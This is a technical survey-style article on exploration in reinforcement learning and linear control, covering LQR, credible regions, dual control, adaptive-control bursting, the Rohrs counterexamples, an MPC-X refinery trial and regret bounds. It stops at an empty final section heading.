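# Robust and targeted exploration in reinforcement learning and control

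## Why a learning controller must experiment, and how an experiment can do damage

Robust and targeted exploration is an approach to reinforcement learning and control engineering for systems that the designer knows only in part. Reinforcement learning studies programs that improve their decisions by trial and error. Control engineering studies how to steer a physical process, called the plant, by measuring it and adjusting its inputs. In both fields, a rule for choosing inputs (a policy in reinforcement learning, a controller in engineering) works well only if it suits the plant, and nobody can find out how the plant responds without varying the inputs. Exploration, which engineers also call excitation or probing, means choosing inputs at least partly to learn how the plant responds.

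Exploration disturbs the plant while it lasts. If the plant needs constant correction to stay upright or below its temperature limit, a badly chosen experiment can wreck the equipment before the data are of any use. Much of the theory concerns linear systems, where researchers can calculate both how much they would learn from an experiment and how risky it is.

### A linear plant and its best controller

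The standard model describes the plant by a state x(t), a list of n measured numbers that changes from one time step to the next:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

Here u(t) is the list of m inputs and w(t) is random noise with variance σ² in each component. The matrix A determines how the state carries over from one step to the next, and B determines how the inputs affect it. A linear state feedback sets u(t) = K x(t), where K is a constant gain matrix. This gives x(t+1) = (A + BK) x(t) + w(t), so A + BK determines how the controlled plant behaves. If all eigenvalues of A + BK have magnitude below 1, the closed loop is stable, meaning that the effect of every disturbance dies away and the variance of the state settles at a finite value. If any eigenvalue has magnitude above 1, disturbances grow geometrically until something saturates or breaks.

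Many gains may stabilize the same plant, and a cost decides between them. The usual choice charges x′Qx + u′Ru at each step (the prime denotes a transpose), where the matrix Q sets the price of deviations from zero and R the price of effort. The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the feedback with the least long-run average cost. For known A and B it has a closed form, K = −(B′PB + R)⁻¹B′PA, where P solves the Riccati equation

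P = A′PA − A′PB(B′PB + R)⁻¹B′PA + Q.

A simple example is a linear system with one state, one input, a = 1.2, b = 1 and noise variance 1. Without control, the effect of each disturbance grows by 20% at every step. With state weight Q = 1 and input weight R = 0.263 in the cost, the Riccati equation gives the optimal gain k = −1. The closed-loop factor a + bk is then 0.2, the state variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.2²) = 1.04, and the average cost is 1.32.

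### What ordinary operation leaves unlearned

When A and B are unknown, the designer has to estimate them from a record of states and inputs. Least squares picks the pair that minimizes the sum of |x(t+1) − A x(t) − B u(t)|² over the record. With z(t) for the state and input stacked in one vector, the solution is

[Â B̂] = (Σ x(t+1) z(t)′)(Σ z(t) z(t)′)⁻¹.

The sum of the outer products z(t) z(t)′ is the information matrix. The larger it is in some direction, the more precisely the record determines the model in that direction. If the matrix is singular, a whole family of models fits the record equally well. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) therefore defines A and B as identifiable from an experiment only if exactly one model is consistent with the experiment's data. *BLISS* (2026) gives a corresponding test for a noiseless record, treating it as a table with one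 row per time step and one column for each state and each input. A and B can be uniquely recovered only if no column is a linear combination of the others.

Plain feedback fails this test because, when u = Kx at every step, each input column is a combination of the state columns, however long the plant runs. In the scalar case with u = −x, the plant obeys x(t+1) = (a − b) x(t) + w(t), so the record determines the difference a − b, about 0.2, but not a and b separately. A plant with a = 0.7 and b = 0.5 would produce a record with exactly the same statistics. The best gain for that plant is −0.77, and a controller that kept using −1 indefinitely would have a control cost about 2.5% above the minimum.

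A natural way to learn is to estimate A and B, design the controller as if the estimates were correct (known as certainty equivalence), and repeat as data come in. Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, recall that this loop can settle at a gain that produces data which no longer improve the estimates. The regret, which is the accumulated cost in excess of the best controller's, then does not level off as it should. The problem is partly specific to LQR, where running a nearly optimal controller does not by itself supply the information needed to find the optimal one. Schemes of the same type do converge to the optimal controller in minimum-variance control, which aims only to keep an output steady.

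The designer can restore the missing information by adding a random signal e(t), so that u = Kx + e, or by switching between gains, since data under k = −1 and k = −0.8 measure two different combinations of a and b. Control theorists call an input persistently exciting when it varies enough to make the table full rank. Excitation worsens control even when nothing goes wrong. In the scalar plant, a random signal of variance 1 doubles the state variance to 2.08 and raises the average cost from 1.32 to 2.89 while it lasts.

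### The set of models that the data allow

A point estimate gives no hint of how wrong it might be. For that the designer needs a credible region: the set of models that contains the true system with a stated high probability, given the data. Umenberger, Schön and colleagues (2019), in *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning*, derive one under Gaussian noise of known variance and a prior that favours no model over another. The posterior distribution of A and B is then Gaussian and centred on the least-squares estimate, which makes the natural region an ellipsoid. They enclose it in a somewhat larger set with a convenient matrix form, made up of all pairs (A, B) for which

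X′DX ≤ I, with X = [Â − A, B̂ − B]′ and D = (information matrix)/(σ²c).

The inequality means that I − X′DX is positive semidefinite. The constant c comes from the chi-squared distribution and grows with the number of unknown parameters and the confidence required. More data make D larger and the region smaller, but only in the directions that the data excited. Enlarging the region makes any design based on it slightly more pessimistic than necessary, except when there is a single state, where the original and enlarged sets are the same.

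Prior knowledge is easy to include. Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential learning and control*, start from a Gaussian prior and add its matrix to D as if it came from earlier data. They rely on the resulting region only when the data record is long. Bartos and colleagues use a different bound, which holds with high probability at all time steps simultaneously and so suits a controller that updates at times not fixed in advance.

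The designer can use a credible region to find a policy's worst-case cost, which is the highest cost it incurs under any model in the region. This requires checking a gain against infinitely many models, usually with a semidefinite program (SDP). A linear program minimizes a linear expression in some unknowns while keeping other linear expressions nonnegative. An SDP also minimizes a linear expression, but its constraints, called linear matrix inequalities, require a symmetric matrix M whose entries are linear in the unknowns to be positive semidefinite, meaning that v′Mv is nonnegative for every vector v.

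The change allows a single constraint to describe a curved boundary. For example, the two-by-two matrix with rows (1, y) and (y, z) is positive semidefinite exactly when z ≥ y², a condition that no finite list of linear constraints can express. The permitted set is still convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. A solution that cannot be improved nearby is therefore the best anywhere, and standard software handles problems of moderate size. For regions of the shape above, a theorem from 2004 converts a requirement on every model in the region into a single matrix inequality with one extra unknown. The 2019 convex program of Umenberger and colleagues relies on that conversion.

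### From dual control to safe exploration

Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced the idea of a controller that must both learn about the plant and steer it, and posed the problem of designing one that is optimal in the statistical sense. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described the two tasks as trial actions "of a cognitive nature" and directive actions that bring the plant to the required state. The tasks conflict because a single input usually has to serve both.

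Control theorists then asked when probing is pointless. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) restates the criterion of Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse: a control has no dual effect if the spread of the estimation error does not depend on the inputs applied so far. The simplest case in which it does depend on the inputs is a system with an unknown input gain b. If the controller's uncertainty about b has variance P, and the controller applies an input u and observes bu plus noise of variance σ², the variance of b falls to Pσ²/(σ² + u²P). A zero input leaves the variance at P, and larger inputs reduce it more. But because b is uncertain, the input also adds u²P to the variance of the next state.

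Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, separated these two effects by expanding the expected future cost around a nominal trajectory into three terms. The first is the cost the plant would incur without randomness. The second, the caution term, covers uncertainty that the present input cannot remove, although the input can raise or lower the cost that uncertainty adds. The third, the probing term, weights the uncertainty that will remain when later decisions are made. In their example, the caution term rises with the size of the input and the probing term falls. The controller chooses the input that minimizes the sum of the three terms.

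They tested this on a plant with one state, two time steps and an unknown input gain, estimating expected costs from 10,000 simulated runs for each control. In one of their seven settings, the prior mean of the gain was zero, so the best guess was that the input had no effect. Certainty equivalence and three more elaborate methods all chose a first input of zero, learned nothing, and had an expected cost of 24.10. The optimal first input was 1.67, which by the formula above cuts the variance of the gain from 0.5 to about 0.06, and the expected cost was 17.60. Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximation probed with too large an input, 2.40, and had an expected cost of 18.70.

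In the other six settings, caution outweighed probing. In the first of them, certainty equivalence applied an input of 2.53 where 1.63 was optimal, and a method that allowed for present uncertainty but ignored future learning (17.24) slightly beat Bar-Shalom and Tse's (17.35). They attributed such results to the short horizon and to what they called accidental learning, in which an input chosen purely for control also revealed the gain. The experiment therefore supports deliberate probing only when ordinary operation leaves something important unlearned. With only two steps in which to use the knowledge, probing was worthwhile in one of the seven settings.

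Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision, can in principle solve the dual control problem exactly. But the calculation has to track the controller's beliefs as well as the plant's state, and Umenberger and colleagues note that the usual method of laying a grid over all the possibilities becomes intractable for systems of even modest dimension. The exact theory is still being developed for much simpler models. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a plant with no dynamics, where each observation is a linear function of the input plus noise, and allow unbounded inputs and quadratically growing costs. For a surrogate problem in which a discrete random variable replaces the Gaussian one, they prove that an optimal stationary policy exists and that the standard algorithms converge to the optimal cost.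 It is not yet known how close the surrogate's optimal costs and policies are to those of the original problem.

Machine learning researchers arrived at the same problem under other names. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) equates Feldbaum's dual control with what computer scientists call Bayesian reinforcement learning, which is choosing actions by considering both the observations already made and those the actions will bring. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, cite a 2016 AI safety paper by Amodei and colleagues for the requirement of safe exploration, meaning that a learning agent must find new behaviour gradually and without catastrophic actions.

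### Robust, targeted and safe

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without causing harm in the process. Wendl and colleagues define it precisely for an agent that learns over many episodes. A separate cost measures harm, and its expected total must stay within a budget in every episode, even early on, when the agent may still perform the task poorly.

Robust exploration keeps performance acceptable for every model still consistent with the data, which in practice means every model in the credible region. If the region contains the true plant with probability 95%, there is a 5% chance that the plant lies outside it, and the actual cost may then exceed the worst-case cost computed over the region.

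Exploration is targeted if the designer chooses it to reduce the uncertainty that matters for the task. The reason to target it, as Umenberger and colleagues write, is that "there is no intrinsic value in reducing uncertainty". Measuring ten parameters to three digits is a waste if the controller's performance depends on an eleventh.

Exploration can be robust without being targeted. For comparison, Umenberger and colleagues built a scheme that combines a gain stabilizing every model in the region with as much random input as a given worst-case cost allows. In their simulations, this scheme gathered more information than their targeted method, by an overall measure of certainty, but still ended with a higher cost.

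It is just as easy to design an experiment that is targeted but not robust. Suppose an engineer wants to measure b in the scalar plant with a = 1.2, and switches the feedback off for ten steps so that it doesn't interfere with a strong test input. The test targets b, but over those ten steps the instability and the noise raise the state variance from about 1 to about 125, not counting the effect of the test input.

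### A worked example with one state

In the plant above, a = 1.2 and b = 1 are now estimates, and the gain k = −1 is designed from them. If the inverse of D is diag(0.01, 0.09), the credible region is an ellipse centered on the estimates that extends 0.1 either way in a and 0.3 either way in b.

The closed-loop factor is a + bk, and over an ellipse a linear expression of this kind deviates from its central value by at most the square root of (1, k) D⁻¹ (1, k)′. The worst factor is therefore

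|a + bk| + √(0.01 + 0.09k²) = 0.2 + 0.316 = 0.516.

The worst case occurs at a = 1.23 and b = 0.72, where the plant is slightly more unstable and much less responsive than estimated. The state variance is then 1/(1 − 0.516²) = 1.36, compared with 1.04 if the estimates are right. Because u = −x, the average cost is a fixed multiple of the variance, so the worst-case cost is also about 31% above the nominal cost.

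The table shows how the worst case changes when the uncertainty does, with the estimates and the gain held fixed.

| Entry for a | Entry for b | Worst closed-loop factor | Worst-case state variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.516 | 1.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.380 | 1.17 |
| 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.504 | 1.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.106 | unbounded |

Cutting the entry for b to a quarter removes more than half of the avoidable excess. The same cut for a removes almost none of it and takes far more data. At 95% confidence with two unknown parameters, c is 5.99. If inputs and states are uncorrelated over the record, the squared inputs must then add up to about 200 to make the cut for b, and the squared states must add up to about 1,800 to make the cut for a. A targeted experiment would therefore focus on measuring b. This choice depends on the controller as much as on the plant, because the formula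 multiplies the entry for b by k². For a plant where a gain of −0.2 was enough, the same two entries would make a the parameter to measure.

Ordinary operation also reveals how well the present controller works. If the estimates did not change, a hundred steps of feedback without excitation would lower the worst-case variance for k = −1 from 1.36 to about 1.18, because data under u = −x measure a − b, the combination on which performance under this gain depends. To learn whether a different gain would work better, the designer needs to know a and b separately, which requires excitation.

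A bound on the worst-case variance also doesn't guarantee safety in every sense. Under the least favourable model, the state has a standard deviation of 1.17, so its magnitude exceeds 3 at about one step in a hundred. If the machine hits a wall at 3, the policy is unsafe even though it is robust in terms of average cost.

In the last row of the table, the designer knows too little about the plant to begin. With an entry of 0.81, the region extends 0.9 either way in b, from 0.1 to 1.9. Suppose a is exactly 1.2. If b is 0.1, the input has little effect, and only gains stronger than −2 stabilize the plant. If b is 1.9, any gain stronger than −1.16 overcorrects and makes the oscillations grow. No fixed gain works in both cases. The best choice, k = −1.2, still has a worst factor of 1.08, so the worst-case cost is infinite for every fixed gain and a robust design has no finite cost to minimize.

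Robust exploration cannot start from such a region without better data, though a small amount may be enough. A fixed gain exists once the entry for b drops below about 0.69, and if the estimates did not change, inputs whose squares sum to 1.3 would lower it that far. The guarantee does not cover those inputs, so they have to come from a simulator, an operator who stands ready to intervene, or trials too short for the instability to build up. Umenberger and colleagues used short trials in their simulations of an unstable plant, collecting the initial data from 500 separate runs of six steps each.

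## Too little excitation in adaptive control, and planned excitation on a distillation column

A designer who fears that an experiment could do damage might skip it and let the controller adapt to data from normal operation. Adaptive control often works this way. An algorithm updates the parameter estimates at every step, and the controller uses them as if they were correct, which is certainty equivalence. By the early 1980s, control theorists had proved that several such schemes keep all signals bounded and bring the output to its target if nothing disturbs the plant and the designer knows basic facts about it, such as its order. The proofs don't require the estimates to be correct, but wrong estimates can destabilize the loop when there are disturbances.

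### Persistent excitation

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give the standard condition under which the estimates do converge to the true values. It concerns the regressor φ(k), the vector of measured signals that multiply the unknown parameters. A bounded regressor is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that

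φ(t)φ(t)′ + φ(t+1)φ(t+1)′ + … + φ(t+T)φ(t+T)′ ≥ αI for every t.

The sum is the information matrix for a single window. The condition requires every window, however late, to contain at least α of information in every direction, so a thorough experiment on the first day does not satisfy it if the plant runs with too little excitation afterwards.

### How good regulation leads to bursting

Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several widely used algorithms can produce sudden large swings that later die down, which control engineers call bursting. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain bursting with a one-output plant, y(k+1) = a y(k) + b u(k), where a and b are unknown and the controller has to hold y at 1.

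Take a = 1.2 and b = 1 again. The controller applies u = −θ₁y + θ₂ and adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ as data arrive. The closed loop is then

y(k+1) = (1.2 − θ₁) y(k) + θ₂.

The ideal values are θ₁ = 1.2 and θ₂ = 1, which bring the output to 1 in a single step. But the output can also stay at 1 with any other pair satisfying θ₂ = θ₁ − 0.2. Holding the output at 1 keeps the regressor at (−1, 1), so the data determine only the difference θ₂ − θ₁, not the individual parameters.

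The usual algorithm corrects the estimates along the regressor, which here is perpendicular to the line of equivalent pairs. A small disturbance tilts the regressor slightly, so each correction also moves the pair a little along the line, and nothing in the data corrects this drift. An engineer watching the output would notice very little, because at θ₁ = 2.0 deviations still shrink by 20% per step.

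At θ₁ = 2.2 the closed-loop factor reaches −1. If the estimates drift on to θ₁ = 2.3 and θ₂ = 2.1, each deviation changes sign and grows by 10% at the next step. If the estimates stayed there, a deviation of 0.01 would exceed 1 after 49 steps, and the output would swing between roughly 0 and 2. The regressor would then alternate between about (−2, 0) and (0, 2), providing information about θ₁ and θ₂ in turn. With this data, the algorithm moves the estimates back to values that stabilize the loop. Once the output settles, it no longer provides this information, and the estimates can drift again from a new pair, which need not be the true one.

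A burst is in effect an experiment on the plant at a time and amplitude that nobody chose. Annaswamy and Fradkov regard bursting as a hazard wherever identification and control run simultaneously, and it also occurs in newer algorithms. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) reproduces it in moving horizon estimation, which fits states and parameters to a window of recent measurements. One sensor in the paper's example measures θx plus noise, so it provides almost no information about θ while the state x stays near zero. During these periods the estimate of θ diverges, and when the input becomes active again, the error in the estimated state grows. The paper penalizes departures from a fixed prior value of θ, which prevents the drift without adding any information.

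### The Rohrs counterexamples

Bursting can occur even when the model has the right form. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examined adaptive control when the model has the wrong form. The controller adjusted two gains on the assumption that the plant was first-order, but the simulated plant had two further modes. These were well damped and about 15 times as fast as the one in the model, and engineers routinely neglect such modes.

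They found a weakness in the adaptation law, which multiplies the output error by a measured signal and integrates the product to obtain the gain. If a sinusoidal disturbance enters the measured output, both the error and the signal contain a sinusoid of the same frequency. The product then generally has a nonzero average, so its integral grows as long as the disturbance lasts. The table lists their runs on this plant.

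| Reference | Disturbance on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output appears to settle, one gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant, 3.0 | output settles with an error, one gain drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the neglected modes delay the response by half a cycle, so feedback meant to reduce the error reinforces it. The last two runs are more worrying because they fail without a disturbance at a special frequency. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving that disturbance only postpones the failure, taking four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use these algorithms only where a known stable backup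 controller or some other safety net could take over.

Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but explained them differently in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant reference is persistently exciting of order one, which is enough to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. The gains could therefore drift along a curve, as in the bursting example, until the neglected modes made the loop unstable. Åström argued that a sinusoidal reference, which determines two parameters, removes the difficulty if its frequency is low enough for the model to hold and its amplitude is large enough to outweigh the noise. When the designer cannot choose the reference, the controller can monitor its own excitation and either add a perturbation or stop adapting when the data are poor.

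The two sides partly agreed. Rohrs and colleagues also thought that the drift could apparently be stopped only by probing signals strong enough to swamp the disturbance. But they pointed out that their destabilizing sinusoids already met the usual measure of sufficient excitation, so the frequency of the excitation also matters. Theorists later quantified the required amplitude for plants with measured states and bounded disturbances. They showed that all signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a known multiple of the largest disturbance. To meet this condition, a plant with large disturbances needs permanently large excitation.

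Other researchers changed the adaptation law instead, adding a correction that pulls the gains back or a projection that confines them to a bounded set. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, used projection to make adaptive control of linear plants with measured states robust to unmodeled dynamics, with flight control in mind. Annaswamy and Fradkov conclude more generally that a controller should behave safely before it has learned the parameters, and so should not depend on learning them. Projection protects the loop, but it requires prior knowledge of where acceptable gains lie and gives the designer no new information about the plant. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, considers some practitioners' distrust of adaptive control warranted and treats bursting and the Rohrs counterexample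 as failures that theory can explain and remedy.

### From tolerated control loss to required accuracy

Permanently exciting a system in every direction is expensive. A process engineer can instead keep a fixed model and run a limited experiment when the model needs updating. Many industrial plants use model predictive control (MPC). The controller predicts the plant's response over a short horizon, chooses the inputs with the lowest predicted cost within operating limits, applies the first of them, and repeats the calculation. As equipment wears or engineers modify it, the model becomes inaccurate and control deteriorates.

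Application-oriented experiment design starts from the loss in control performance that the engineer would tolerate. *Active Application Oriented Learning of Complex Dynamical Systems with Application to MPC* (Hjalmarsson, 2018) measures this loss by comparing the plant's response when the controller uses the true parameters θ₀, y(t, θ₀), with its response when the controller uses the model θ, y(t, θ). The application cost V(θ) is the average of (y(t, θ₀) − y(t, θ))². A model is acceptable if V(θ) ≤ 1/γ, so a larger γ means a stricter requirement. The best experiment is the one that uses the fewest resources while keeping its confidence region, at 99% for instance, inside the set of acceptable models.

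That set can have an awkward shape. The standard approach, as Ebadat, Annergren and colleagues (2013), in *Application Set Approximation in Optimal Input Design for Model Predictive Control*, describe it, is to replace V by a quadratic approximation. The requirement then becomes a matrix inequality,

F ≥ (γp/2) V″(θ₀),

where F is the information about the parameters in the data, p is the number of parameters and V″ is the matrix of second derivatives of the application cost. Where V curves steeply, a small error in the model costs a lot and the experiment has to supply much information. Where V is flat, it need not supply any.

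Hjalmarsson illustrates this with a plant whose output is a weighted sum of past inputs plus noise, in an application where only the sum of the weights matters. A constant input estimates that sum with the least input energy, measured as the sum of the squared inputs. If the noise has variance 1, estimating the sum to within 0.1 with 99% probability takes an energy of about 664, and estimating it to within 0.2 takes about 166. When there are two or more weights, a constant input cannot identify them individually and so is not persistently exciting, but it is still the best input for this purpose. It would be a poor choice for an adaptive controller that kept adjusting every weight, because the weights could drift while their sum stayed right.

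V″ depends on the parameters that the experiment is meant to find, so in practice the engineer substitutes an initial estimate. Hjalmarsson gives a theorem for repeating the design as the estimates improve. If the plant is stable and linear and the model can represent it exactly, the accuracy is asymptotically as good as if the designer had known the true parameters from the start. Neither condition is certain in a refinery, and the theorem does not limit how far the output may deviate while the design is being repeated.

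### The trial on a working column

Earlier designs specified the frequency content of the input, which made it hard to respect limits on its individual values. Larsson, Annergren and colleagues, in *Model predictive control with integrated experiment design for output error systems*, put the information requirement into the MPC problem itself. Hjalmarsson calls this controller MPC-X, for model predictive control with experimental constraints. At each step it minimizes the usual cost within the usual limits, but the data collected so far and the data planned over the horizon must together supply a prescribed fraction of the required information, which rises gradually to one. The problem is not convex because the information depends on products of inputs. The controller therefore treats the matrix of these products as a separate unknown and drops the requirement that it have rank one. This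 gives a semidefinite program whose solution approximates that of the original problem.

In a simulation of connected water tanks, Hjalmarsson compared an MPC that collects the required information as fast as possible with one that only keeps its input persistently exciting. The first needed 82 samples and the second 211. The faster controller disturbed the tank level more per step, with an output variance of 0.146 against 0.120, but its summed squared deviation over the whole experiment was lower, at about 12 against 25.

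Larsson, Rojas and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control with excitation (MPC-X)*, then tested the method on an industrial depropanizer during normal operation at Sasol's synthetic fuels refinery in Secunda, South Africa. A depropanizer is a distillation column that separates hydrocarbons with three carbon atoms from those with four. The controller had to hold the concentration of four-carbon hydrocarbons in a side stream at a set point. It did so mainly by changing two inputs, the ratio of side stream to feed and the pressure difference across the column.

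The researchers deliberately degraded the model instead of waiting for it to age. They changed its poles, which determine how quickly the modeled column responds, and then let MPC-X collect data for a new model while the column kept producing. They set the level of excitation by hand. MPC-X excited the two inputs that matter for control. It did not excite a third input, which the controller seldom uses, but operators moved that input during the run.

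Hjalmarsson's plots cover about 1,250 minutes (21 hours). Their scales run from 52 to 62% for the side-stream ratio, from 34 to 40 kilopascals for the pressure difference and from 0 to 800 parts per million for the concentration. The swings can't have been larger than these ranges, but the plots don't show how much of them the experiment caused, because the feed was also varying. Hjalmarsson reports no variance for the excitation period itself, so it is unclear how much the experiment reduced product quality.

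The variance of the concentration was 95,000 with the degraded model and 36,000 with the re-identified model. This 62% reduction corresponds to a fall in the standard deviation from about 308 to 190 parts per million. The variance of the feed's four-carbon content was about 9% higher in the second period, so a steadier feed does not explain the improvement. But the researchers had deliberately handicapped the baseline controller, so the figures show recovery from a known fault and do not establish that the new model was better than the original. Larsson and colleagues report that the updated models performed better in all their experiments, though they had some implementation problems.

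The excitation was targeted because the application cost determined the required information, but it was not robust because MPC-X predicted the column's behavior from a single estimated model. The method also assumed a model that does not describe the disturbances, a limitation Hjalmarsson acknowledges.

A trial on a working plant includes effects that a simulation has only if someone adds them. Rohrs and colleagues found their instability because they added two neglected modes to the simulated plant, whereas a real column has its neglected dynamics whether or not anyone has thought of them. The Secunda trial also included a changing feed and operators who intervened for their own reasons, and the re-identified model still improved control. But one column is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Even ten independent trials without an accident would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with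 a true rate of about one accident in four.

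## Random noise around a working controller: its cost and its optimality

At Secunda the researchers chose the level of excitation by hand. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, theorists can calculate how much excitation is worthwhile, and they have done so most thoroughly for naive exploration, the crudest kind. The learner keeps a working controller and adds random noise to the control inputs, without regard to which parameters matter. This takes a few lines of code and no experiment design, so a targeted method is worth its extra complexity only if it performs better.

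### Regret

Over T steps, the regret of a learning controller is

Regret(T) = Σ [x(t)′Qx(t) + u(t)′Ru(t)] − T J\*,

where J\* is the average cost of the best controller for the true plant. The sum includes the cost of the noise, the loss from controllers based on wrong models and whatever went wrong at the start.

A controller that never improves has regret proportional to the number of steps, T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average cost approaches the optimum. With regret of order T^(2/3), the excess cost per step shrinks like T^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many steps, compared with a hundred times as many when regret is of order √T.

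### A robust controller, redesigned in epochs

In 2011 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári showed that regret of order √T is possible. Their method acts on the most favourable model in the confidence region, and finding that model means solving a nonconvex problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, accepted a worse rate in exchange for computations that a standard solver can handle. Their algorithm needs a controller that already stabilizes the plant. It runs in epochs, each twice as long as the one before, and repeats four steps:

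1. Run the current controller for the whole epoch, adding independent Gaussian noise to every input. The variance of the noise shrinks with the length of the epoch to the power −1/3.
2. Fit A and B to the epoch's data by least squares.
3. Calculate a number ε that exceeds the errors in A and B with high probability.
4. Design the next controller so that it stabilizes every model within ε of the estimates.

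The design step optimizes the closed-loop response instead of the gain K. Under linear feedback, every state and input is a weighted sum of past disturbances. For given A and B, the weights must satisfy linear equations, and the design problem is convex in the weights but not in K. An error in the model acts like an extra feedback loop around the planned response. If √2 ε times the response's peak amplification of disturbances is at most some γ below 1, the plant stays stable and the square root of the cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) times its planned value. The algorithm uses semidefinite programs to minimize the planned value divided by 1 − γ. When ε is large, the response must therefore amplify disturbances little, even if one that amplified them more would have a lower cost on the estimated model.

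Dean and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the plant remains stable throughout, the model error falls like T^(−1/3), and regret grows like T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The exploration is robust because each new controller tolerates every model within the error bound, but it isn't targeted, since every input receives the same amount of noise. The algorithm also requires prior knowledge of the size of the optimal gain and how fast the optimal closed loop settles, which someone who doesn't know the plant can at best bound.

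They compared the algorithm with three others in 500 simulated runs on a slightly unstable plant with three states. One chose the most favourable model, one drew a plausible model at random, and one used certainty equivalence with the same noise. All four had very similar regret, but the robust controllers had consistently lower long-run cost when each epoch's controller was evaluated as if it ran forever without further updates. This matters to an engineer who may want to switch the learning off. The simulations used the actual model errors instead of calculated bounds for every method, so they don't show how cautious the robust design would be in practice, though a separate check found that this substitution had little effect on regret.

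The two competing methods that added no noise estimated the model about as well as the robust method did. Dean and colleagues suggest that switching controllers between epochs excites the system more than the theory accounts for.

### Why a small model error costs so little

The T^(2/3) rate comes from a bound in which the controller's loss is proportional to the model error. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show that certainty equivalence does better once the error is small: its loss is proportional to the square of the error. They start from an exact formula for any stabilizing gain K,

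J(K) − J\* = tr[Σ(K) (K − K\*)′(R + B′PB)(K − K\*)],

where K\* is the optimal gain, Σ(K) is the steady-state covariance of the state under K and P solves the Riccati equation for the true plant. The formula contains no term proportional to K − K\*, because the cost is flat at its minimum. A small model error shifts the gain by a proportional amount, and the loss is then quadratic.

In the scalar plant, the weight R + b²P is 1.58. The formula gives these losses for gains weaker than the optimal −1.

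| Gain | Error in the gain | Closed-loop factor | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3% |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.7% |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 30% |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 309% |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | unbounded |

Doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. For larger errors the loss grows faster, because Σ(K) also increases as the closed loop approaches instability.

A robust controller gives up some performance because it guards against every model within ε, including many that are worse than the true one. The bound on its loss is proportional to ε. But certainty equivalence, as Mania and colleagues stress, requires a much smaller error before it is guaranteed to stabilize the plant. How small depends on the plant. If a = 1 and b is tiny but positive, an estimate of b = 0 is almost correct, yet no gain stabilizes the estimated plant, so the design fails. Robust design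 is therefore more useful when the model is still poor, and certainty equivalence when it is good.

### The balance between noise and error

Exploration noise is a deliberate deviation from the best input, so it has the same weight in the cost as a deviation caused by an error in the gain. In the scalar plant, noise of variance s² adds 1.58 s² to the average cost.

To see what the noise buys, write u = −x + e, where e is the noise. The plant becomes

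x(t+1) = (a − b) x(t) + b e(t) + w(t).

The disturbances keep x moving, so after T steps the learner can estimate a − b with an error variance of about 1/T even without exploration. It needs e to estimate b separately, and the error variance of that estimate is about 1/(s²T). Because the loss is quadratic, the resulting controller's extra loss per step is proportional to the same quantity.

Suppose the learner explores for T steps and then uses the estimated model for another T. The regret is roughly

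c₁ s²T + c₂/s²,

where the first term is the cost of the noise and the second is the cost of the remaining error. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at s² = √(c₂/(c₁T)). The regret is then 2√(c₁c₂T), which is of order √T.

In the scalar plant, c₁ is 1.58. An error of size d in b, with a − b correct, changes the calculated gain by about d/6, so c₂ is about 0.046. For T = 10,000, the best noise variance is 0.0017 and the regret is about 54, compared with a total cost of about 26,000 over the 20,000 steps. This regret figure leaves out a small fixed loss from the error in a − b.

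If the loss were proportional to the error instead of its square, the second term would be of order √T/s. The best noise variance would be of order T^(−1/3) and the regret of order T^(2/3), which is the rate of Dean and colleagues. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret would be 10,000 instead of 1,000. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first observing that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves regret of order √T.

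With so little noise, the model remains inaccurate. In the example above, the standard deviation of the estimate of b is still 0.24 after 10,000 steps, although the error in the gain is only about 0.04. Dean and colleagues prove that, for large T, expected regret is at least a constant times the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, minus a fixed amount. Halving the error in the least-known direction therefore requires about four times the regret. Their bound suggests that if an algorithm's regret is of order √T, its model error can shrink no faster than T^(−1/4). An engineer who also needs an accurate model for another purpose, such as fault detection, must add more excitation than the control task warrants.

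### Why no algorithm beats the square root

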